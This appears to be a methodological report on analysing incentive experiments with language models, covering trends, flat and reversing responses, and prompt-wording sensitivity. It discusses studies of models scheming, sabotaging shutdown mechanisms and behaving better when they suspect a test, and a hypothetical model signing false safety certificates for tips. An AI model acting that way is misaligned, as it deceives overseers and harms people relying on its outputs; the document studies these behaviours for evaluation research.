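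The claim that no step falls by more than 2.5 points needs no correction for testing three steps, because all three tests must succeed. If any step did fall by more than that, its test would have at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing it. The claim that at least one step falls does need a correction, because one success out of three would be enough to support it. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by three, or by 15 if the researcher searches all five templates.

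Differences between adjacent steps are sometimes too small to test separately, even when the overall response clearly rises and then falls. The two-lines test instead fits one straight line up to a break point and another beyond it. The result counts as a reversal only if the two slopes have opposite signs and are both significant. With four tips, each line would have only two or three points, so five or more stake levels are preferable. The researcher should set the break point in advance or test it on new runs, because regression to the mean makes both slopes look too steep around a peak chosen from the data.

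### Showing that a response is flat

A non-significant slope does not show that the stakes have no effect on a model's behaviour. To support that claim, the researcher has to choose the largest slope that would be too small to matter and rule out anything larger. With a margin of 2 points per step, for example, the researcher runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the slope is above −2 and one for whether it is below +2. The response counts as flat if both tests are significant, which happens when the 90 percent confidence interval for the slope lies between −2 and +2.

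The interval for the five templates runs from −0.6 to 5.3 points per step. It includes both zero and slopes well above the 2-point margin, so the data establish neither a trend nor a flat response. If the true slope were zero and the scatter between templates stayed the same, the researcher would need at least 20 templates for an 80 percent chance of showing that the slope is within 2 points of zero. A margin of 2 points per step allows a change of up to 6 points between $10 and $10,000, which the researcher may or may not consider negligible.

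Luettgau and colleagues suggest that two estimates are equivalent when their intervals overlap completely. This rule has no margin, and imprecise estimates are more likely to pass it, because small experiments give wide intervals that overlap easily. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference and compare it with a margin.

The average slope across templates can be near zero even when individual templates have slopes of +4 and −4. The slope within one template can also be zero if a rise is followed by an equal fall. Supporting the claim that the model ignores stakes therefore also requires showing that the slopes of individual templates and the differences between stake levels are small.

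### Floors and ceilings

The signing rate under template C is so low that it has little room to fall, and a rate of 95 percent would have little room to rise. Log odds partly allow for this. The increase from 5 to 15 percent under template C multiplies the odds by more than three, while the slightly larger increase in percentage points under template B, from 30 to 41 percent, multiplies them by 1.6. With slopes in log odds, the t statistic for the five templates is 2.10 rather than 1.71. The choice of scale can change how strong the evidence looks and how much the templates seem to differ, although the rate under template E falls on either scale.

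Log odds are undefined when a template produces no signings, because the odds are then zero. Hothorn and Schaarschmidt add half a count to both the events and the non-events, so 0 signings in 100 runs become 0.5 in 101. This makes the calculation possible but adds no information about whether the tip matters.

A template that gives WAIT in every run has a slope of exactly zero and no visible sampling noise. It could therefore dominate the average in an analysis that weights slopes by precision, even though an effect may be hidden at the floor. Researchers should report how many templates sat at a floor or ceiling, and use a pilot to find a scenario with rates in the middle of the scale.

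### Ten models in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game experiment by Polachek and colleagues shows how far a trend and a monotonic response can differ in real data. The models proposed how to split stakes of 20 to 200,000 rupees. Half of the 300 queries at each stake stated that the model already had 493 rupees, and the other half stated that it had none. The table gives the average offer as a percentage of the stake.

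| Model | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.5 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 32.1 | 25.3 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 28.1 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.8 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
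| Kimi K1.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

(The paper's list of versions gives identifiers for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 beside the names GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.)

Polachek and colleagues regressed offers on the logarithm of the stake using a Tobit model, which allows for offers that pile up at a limit such as zero. Combining two versions of the prompt, they found a negative coefficient for seven of the ten models, and the coefficient was significant for six of them. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's average offer fell at every increase in the stake, although one would conclude from the coefficients alone that most models offer a smaller share as the stakes rise, as the villagers in the original study did.

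Opus 4.1 had one of the steepest negative regression coefficients, although its offers rose sharply as the stake went from 20 to 200 rupees, fell steeply at 2,000 and then partly recovered. The published tests of neighbouring stakes show that the first three changes are far too large to be sampling noise. GPT-4's offers meet the two-lines test for a reversal, rising by 7.7 points per step up to 2,000 rupees and falling by 6 points per step after that, with each slope more than nine standard errors from zero. The regression nevertheless gives GPT-4 a significant positive coefficient.

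A fitted slope can be close to zero even when the response varies widely, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the first version of the prompt, the model's coefficient was zero to three decimal places, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change of even 1 point per tenfold increase. Yet its average offer more than quadrupled and then fell back. The model also gave no usable answer in 280 of 1,500 queries, most often at 2,000 rupees, so the missing answers may have distorted the shape of the response.

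The paper describes DeepSeek-R1's offers as flat for stakes above 20 rupees, and none of the differences between neighbouring stakes in that range is significant. An equivalence test with a margin of 3 percentage points would support this description, but the offers average only about 3 percent of the stake, so they could double or fall to zero and still be within the margin.

Even the steady fall in the share Gemini 1.5 Pro offered is doubtful as a response to stakes. Under the game's instructions, a proposer should offer the minimum possible amount. A player who therefore always offered one rupee would give 5 percent of 20 rupees, 0.5 percent of 200 and 0.05 percent of 2,000. Gemini's average offers work out at roughly 1, 3, 6 and 20 rupees for the first four stakes, so they rose in rupees. Polachek and colleagues interpret the falling share as a sign that the model takes the value of the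 stakes into account, but much of the fall comes from dividing by a larger stake.

The fall also looks less certain after correction for testing ten AI models. The weakest of Gemini's four steps, from 2,000 to 20,000 rupees, has a two-sided p-value of 0.023, or about 0.012 for a one-sided test of a fall predicted in advance. The claim requires a fall at all four steps, so it is only as strong as the evidence for this one. Multiplying by ten, because any of the ten models could have produced the pattern, gives about 0.12. Luettgau and colleagues say that a hierarchical statistical model makes such corrections unnecessary, since it estimates everything together and pulls extreme results towards the average. That argument depends on the AI models being similar enough for the results from one to inform the estimates for the others, which these ten hardly are.

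People's responses are not clearly monotonic either. Average offers in the original study fell from 24 percent to 17, 14 and then 12 percent, but only the first drop was statistically significant, and only 24 people made offers at the highest stake.

### A sentence repeated

The standard errors in the data behind the table all come from repeated runs of nearly the same prompt. Polachek and colleagues tested a second version that added "Respond as if you are human" near the end, which they expected to make the offers more generous. The prompt already opened with an instruction to respond as if human, so the addition was close to a neutral edit.

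In the regression, the change in prompt wording raised offers by 30 percentage points of the stake for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4, but lowered Sonnet 4.5's by 7. Raising the stake from 20 to 200,000 rupees lowered Kimi's fitted offer by only about 6 points. Most of the models that became more generous had already been offering more than people do, so Polachek and colleagues attribute the change to sensitivity to wording, not to an understanding of how people behave.

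The sentence also changed some of the slopes. These are the changes in the offer for each tenfold increase in the stake, in percentage points, converted from the published coefficients:

| Model | Without the added sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | −4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.8 | −2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
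| GPT-4o | −0.5 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.1 had almost the same slope in both versions. With the added sentence, Sonnet 4.5 always offered exactly 30 percent, so there was no response to estimate. DeepSeek-R1's slope changed sign and was significant in both versions. GPT-4o's slope also changed sign, though its first slope was not significant, and the paper's text does not list it as an exception.

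For Opus 4.1, the published coefficient for both prompts together is about ten standard errors from zero. If we treat the two prompts as a sample of possible templates, the average slope is −2.4 points with a standard error of 1.9, so t is about −1.2. With one degree of freedom, t would have to be beyond ±12.7 to be significant at the 5% level.

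## What steady, flat, reversing and wording-dependent responses support

In an incentive experiment, the measured behaviour can rise steadily as the incentive grows, stay flat, reverse direction or change with the prompt template. Each of these results has more than one possible explanation, but a further run can often rule some out.

### A steady rise

If the signing rate in the pump test rises with the tip under nearly all of thirty templates while the placebo slopes stay flat, the size of the tip almost certainly affects the model's behaviour. A misread date or a habit of picking the last option would not produce this pattern. This does not show that the model wants money, because it may be signing to please a client who seems eager. It may also be writing what a person in its position would do, because it learned from human text that large bribes work better than small ones.

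In an invented example, a researcher starts by giving a 10 percent chance that the model wants the money, 40 percent that it wants to please the client, and 50 percent that early signing is a malfunction unrelated to tips. Suppose the chance of seeing a steady rise is 80 percent under the first explanation, 60 percent under the second and 5 percent under the third. After seeing one, the researcher should use Bayes' rule to change the chances of the three explanations to 23, 70 and 7 percent. A malfunction is now much less likely, but the odds of wanting the money against wanting to please the client have moved only from 1:4 to 1:3.

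In a further run, the client could ask for the full 60 minutes whatever the tip. A model that signs to please the client should then stop responding to the tip. If the slope is four times as likely to persist in a model that wants the money as in one that wants to please the client, seeing it persist would raise the odds that the model wants the money from 1:3 to 4:3. Another run could pay the tip to a stranger. If the slope stayed the same, that would suggest the model was not responding to the tip for its own gain.

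Imitation is harder to test for, because a good imitator of a greedy person makes the same choices as a greedy person. It also makes little difference to the people who rely on the pump whether a greedy person or a good imitator signed the certificate.

The goal may also come from the prompt. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, so a model can score highly while pursuing only what the user asked for.

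In the SchemeArena scenarios, Ruan and colleagues found scheming in 22 to 32 percent of runs with no added goal or pressure. Describing consequences such as replacement raised the rate by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points, while writing a long-term goal into the prompt raised it to between 74 and 81 percent. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the goal, because the researchers selected the scenarios using prompts that contained it. Still, if misbehaviour rises with the stakes in a prompt that supplies a goal, the most likely explanation is that the model is pursuing that goal.

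### A flat response

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 commercial models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. One prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another stated that there was no payment. Two more repeated these but cast the model as a human participant, and a control prompt mentioned neither money nor a role. Each model tried each task 20 times under every prompt. Average accuracy was between 68.1 and 68.6 percent under all five prompts.

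This null result is fairly precise. Without the human role, the promise of payment changed the log odds of a correct answer by 0.045, with a standard error of 0.070. That is about half a percentage point of accuracy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −1 to +2 points, so an average effect of 5 points on these tasks is very unlikely. Some of the printed p-values exceed 1, which is impossible, but the estimates and standard errors are enough to check the conclusion.

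Larger effects could still exist in parts of the data. The models scored at least 90 percent on four of the tasks, which left little room for improvement. If payment had no effect on those four, an average gain of 2 points across all the tasks would mean an average gain of 4 points on the others. The interval for a single model is about 7 points either way.

Belotti and colleagues also looked for opposite effects that might cancel out, by plotting the difference for each combination of model and task. Most differences were within 10 points, and they followed no clear pattern. But with 20 runs under each prompt and an accuracy near 50 percent, a difference would need to be about 30 points to stand out from sampling noise. The plots make large opposite effects unlikely, but noise could easily hide moderate ones.

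The paper's explanation is that language models have no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computation. This is doubtful for models that reason before they answer, since they can vary how much they write. Everitt and colleagues found that most models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task and much worse when it was part of building a tower, often because they took too few measurements. The models could evidently have done more. In the payment experiment, a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, including reasoning, may have left little room for extra work.

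Everitt and colleagues offer a way to tell a model that is already doing its best from one that is holding back. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score within the model's abilities − random score).

Everitt and colleagues test the necessary skills separately to estimate the best score a model could achieve. Suppose random choices would build a 15-centimetre tower, full use of the model's skills would build one of 18 centimetres, and the model builds one of 17. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gained two of the three centimetres available above the random result. When goal-directedness is near 1, a flat response to payment may just mean that the model had little room to improve. At 2/3, a flat response means that the model had room to improve and the payment didn't make it do so. Everitt and colleagues found that prompts meant to motivate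 the models helped only somewhat.

A flat response in one measure can go with a clear response in another. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short prefixes, including the promise of a $1,000 reward, to a wide range of tasks and tested five models from 2024 or earlier. Every motivating prefix raised the models' own ratings of how motivated they were. Attaching the reward to one of two tasks also made a model more likely to choose it. But the quality of the work improved only under some combinations of model and prefix. A researcher who measured only quality could have called the response flat and missed the strong effect of money on self-reports.

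Demotivating prefixes lowered the ratings and the quality of the work. One told the model there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction to do less, so the quality may have dropped because the model was simply complying. In every model except Llama, the threat of losing money had a stronger effect than the promise of gaining it, as it often does in people. But each prefix had only one wording, so the difference could come from the wording.

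The relevant measure in an incentive experiment is the misbehaviour itself. All five prompts in the payment experiment asked for the greatest possible accuracy, so the money gave the models no reason to do anything they weren't already supposed to do. A tip for issuing a false certificate conflicts with a rule, and a null result on sudokus is weak evidence of how a model will handle that conflict.

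### Opposite effects that average to nothing

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini a set of hard science questions 100 times each under several prompts. Starting the prompt with "Please" instead of "I order you to" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions by up to 60 percentage points. Accuracy rose on some questions and fell on others, and the differences balanced out over the whole set.

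The 60-point changes are the largest of many, so chance probably exaggerates them a little. But with 100 runs under each prompt, the standard error of a difference is at most 7 points, so most of the change must be real. Because politeness is not an incentive, these results show how much the noise floor can vary from one question to the next.

A larger tip could likewise raise signing in some scenarios and lower it in others, so the researcher has to run each scenario enough times to estimate its slope separately.

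Variation between scenarios also makes the average less precise. If effects have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is 1.4 points over 200 questions but 6.3 points over ten scenarios. An observed average of zero over ten scenarios would still be compatible with a true effect of more than 10 points in either direction. Most incentive experiments use closer to ten scenarios than 200, so their null results often cannot rule out an effect large enough to matter.

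### A reversal at high stakes

Suppose signing rises up to a tip of $1,000 and falls at $10,000, and the fall is too large for sampling noise. The model may apply a threshold, for example by treating any payment above a certain sum as a bribe that it must refuse. It may find the offer suspicious and conclude that it is dealing with a fraud or a test. Or the string "$10,000" may have some association that has nothing to do with its value. These explanations predict different results in further runs:

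| Further run | Threshold | Suspicion | Odd phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips of $8,000, $12,000 and $20,000 | Low above a certain sum | Low wherever the sum seems implausible | Low only at $10,000 |
| "Ten thousand dollars" in words | Still low | Still low | Rises again |
| The same $10,000 where such fees are normal | Still low | Rises again | Still low |

The predictions are imperfect, because the threshold may depend on what fees are normal. A researcher can also ask the model, in separate runs, whether the scenario looks like a test. If the model treats the scenario as a likely test only at the highest tip, and behaves better for that reason, its good behaviour there is poor evidence of how it would respond to a genuine offer of the same size.

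Refusals need to be counted separately. Suppose the model signs in 45 of 100 runs at $1,000 and waits in the rest, while at $10,000 it signs in 25, waits in 25 and refuses to answer in 50. The signing rate has fallen from 45 to 25 percent of all runs but risen from 45 to 50 percent of the runs with an answer. Neither comparison is enough alone, because the model might have waited in the runs where it refused. In the pain experiment, Claude 3 Opus refused often at "extremely intense" and rarely at "excruciating", so refusals at extreme stakes can also depend on the wording.

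*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) shows how a matched control can expose an effect of phrasing. The benchmark gave software tools neutral names such as "qubit", "stone" and "fish". Attacks on AI agents succeeded less often when these were replaced with names that mentioned a threat. The agents may have understood the warning, but the new names also had a different form. Neutral names in this new form reproduced most of the effect on GPT-5 mini. For Claude Haiku 4.5, attack success fell from 9 to 5 percent with the threatening names, but the control was inconclusive.

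A reversal is a wording artefact only if an odd phrase in the prompt caused it. If the model reversed because the sum crossed a threshold, or because it had good reason to be suspicious, then it took account of the sum and the situation, which a system pursuing a goal might also do. For example, a thief who leaves a wallet lying in an empty street because he suspects a trap may still want money.

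### A response that depends on the wording

There is more disagreement about how to interpret a wording-dependent response. On one view, a model that has a goal should pursue it however the prompt is worded, just as a person who wants $1,000 will want it whether the offer comes in a paragraph or on a form. Kenton and colleagues proposed a test for agents under which behaviour should change when the consequences of an action change. If a model responds to a tip offered in a paragraph but ignores the same tip on a form, an association with particular words is a simpler explanation than a goal.

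People who hold the opposing view point out that humans are inconsistent too, and nobody concludes from this that they don't care about money. In the 1970s, psychologists found that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, yet set a higher selling price for the riskier one.

A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same pattern in four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With the lowest reasoning settings, the models' choices and prices disagreed 48 percent of the time. With the highest settings, this fell to 31 percent. The models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 25 percent of cases, and did the opposite in only 5 percent. Noise alone would not favour one direction so strongly. The models were much more consistent when one gamble was clearly better than the other. Asking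 for a choice may put more weight on the probability, while asking for a price may put more weight on the prize. Similarly, the form in the pump test may put more weight on the rule, while the paragraph may put more weight on the tip.

The comparison with people shows that a brittle response is compatible with having a goal, not that it is evidence of one. People's interest in money is clear from how they work, save and bargain over many years, so one odd result about gambles hardly affects that conclusion. For a language model, the incentive experiment may be most of the evidence, so an odd result matters more.

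In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found even less coherence when they changed the gamble itself. They asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, and the prize doubles with every further toss. The chance of winning each prize halves as the prize doubles, so every possible toss adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. People still offer only small sums, and so did the models, with a median bid of $10 at the more random of two settings.

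When the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 of the 28 models bid its new expected value of $21. The limit can only make the game worse, because it removes the largest prizes. Yet at least a dozen models must have raised their bids, since half had bid no more than $10 for the unlimited game. They seem to have given a conventional cautious answer to the famous version and calculated their answer to the limited one, whose expected value is finite. A low bid in the original game was therefore poor evidence that a model was generally cautious about risk.

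In another variant, the prompt gave the player a low-, middle- or high-income job. Only four to six of the 28 models, depending on the setting, raised their bids steadily with income as people would. Three bids can fall in six orders, so if all orders were equally likely, about five of the 28 models would show a steady rise by chance. Ties between round-number bids would make a chance rise somewhat rarer, but the result gives little reason to think that even these models were responding to income. The prompt also used only one job title for each income level, such as registered nurse, and people may associate a job with more than its salary.

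A weak goal would also produce a response that depends on wording. Suppose the goal adds 3 points per step to the signing rate, and differences in wording make the slope vary across templates with a standard deviation of 5 points. The slope would then be negative under 27 percent of templates even with unlimited runs, compared with 50 percent if there were no goal. Testing more templates helps distinguish these cases, because the average slope would be about 1.9 standard errors from zero with ten templates and 3.3 with thirty. The average can therefore reveal a weak general response to stakes, but that response could still have any of the explanations that apply to a steady rise.

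The hypothesis that only some contexts trigger a goal is harder to test until the researcher names the trigger, because some trigger could explain almost any set of results. If the slope was steep in the templates with a sentence saying that nobody would check the certificate, new templates with that sentence should also have steep slopes, and the same templates without it should not. Adding the sentence isn't a neutral edit, since a lower risk of discovery changes the incentive, so the response would be conditional rather than brittle.

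Shutdown experiments raise the same issue. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials across 13 models. Some models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and attributed the resistance to a misguided attempt to complete the task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority.

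If a clear order stops a model from resisting shutdown, that counts against a strong desire to survive, but a weaker one might also give way. Varying the stakes could help distinguish a desire to survive from a desire to finish the task. A model that wants to survive should resist permanent deletion more than a one-minute pause. A model that wants to finish its task should resist more when the shutdown would prevent more of the work, and should not resist deletion once the work is done.

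Much of the dispute is about how likely a brittle response would be if the model had a goal. Suppose a pure wording artefact would produce a brittle response 70 percent of the time. Someone who thinks a goal would produce one only 10 percent of the time should divide the odds of a goal by seven after seeing one. Someone who thinks the figure is 50 percent should lower the odds by less than a third. The lower figure is reasonable for a strong, general goal and the higher one for a weak goal, so a brittle response is good evidence against a strong, general goal but only slight evidence against a weak one.

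### The average and the worst wording

A model can be unsafe whether or not it has a goal. Suppose a larger tip raises the rate of signing false certificates by 40 points under one template and lowers it by 2 points under each of nineteen others. The average change is an increase of 0.1 points, which looks like no effect. But if a company uses the first template, the larger tip will lead the model to sign 40 more false certificates in every 100 tests.

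The main objection to focusing on the worst template is that hardly anyone may ever write it. If the wording occurs by accident in one prompt in a thousand, those 40 points add only 0.04 points to the overall rate. But a dishonest client who wants a false certificate can try different wordings until one works, so the wording's rarity in ordinary use offers little protection.

Meincke and colleagues found that the passing standard makes a similar difference on exams. GPT-4o scored highest when it had to answer a question correctly in most of 100 attempts. When all 100 answers had to be correct, it barely beat guessing with most prompts. A company that issues safety certificates needs something closer to the stricter standard.

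Small samples of templates also tend to miss rare failures. If 2 percent of wordings are dangerous, twenty independent templates will include none of them 67 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of including at least one requires 149 templates. A clean result from twenty templates may therefore be good evidence about the average response but very weak evidence about the worst.

Researchers should report the mean and spread of the slopes across templates, and identify the worst templates. For those, they should give signing rates from new runs as well as slopes, because a template that produces false certificates in 60 percent of runs at every tip size has a slope of zero. They should also state how many templates they tried. Publishing the text of the worst templates lets others check whether those templates offer the same incentive as the rest, but it shows dishonest clients which wording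 produces false certificates.
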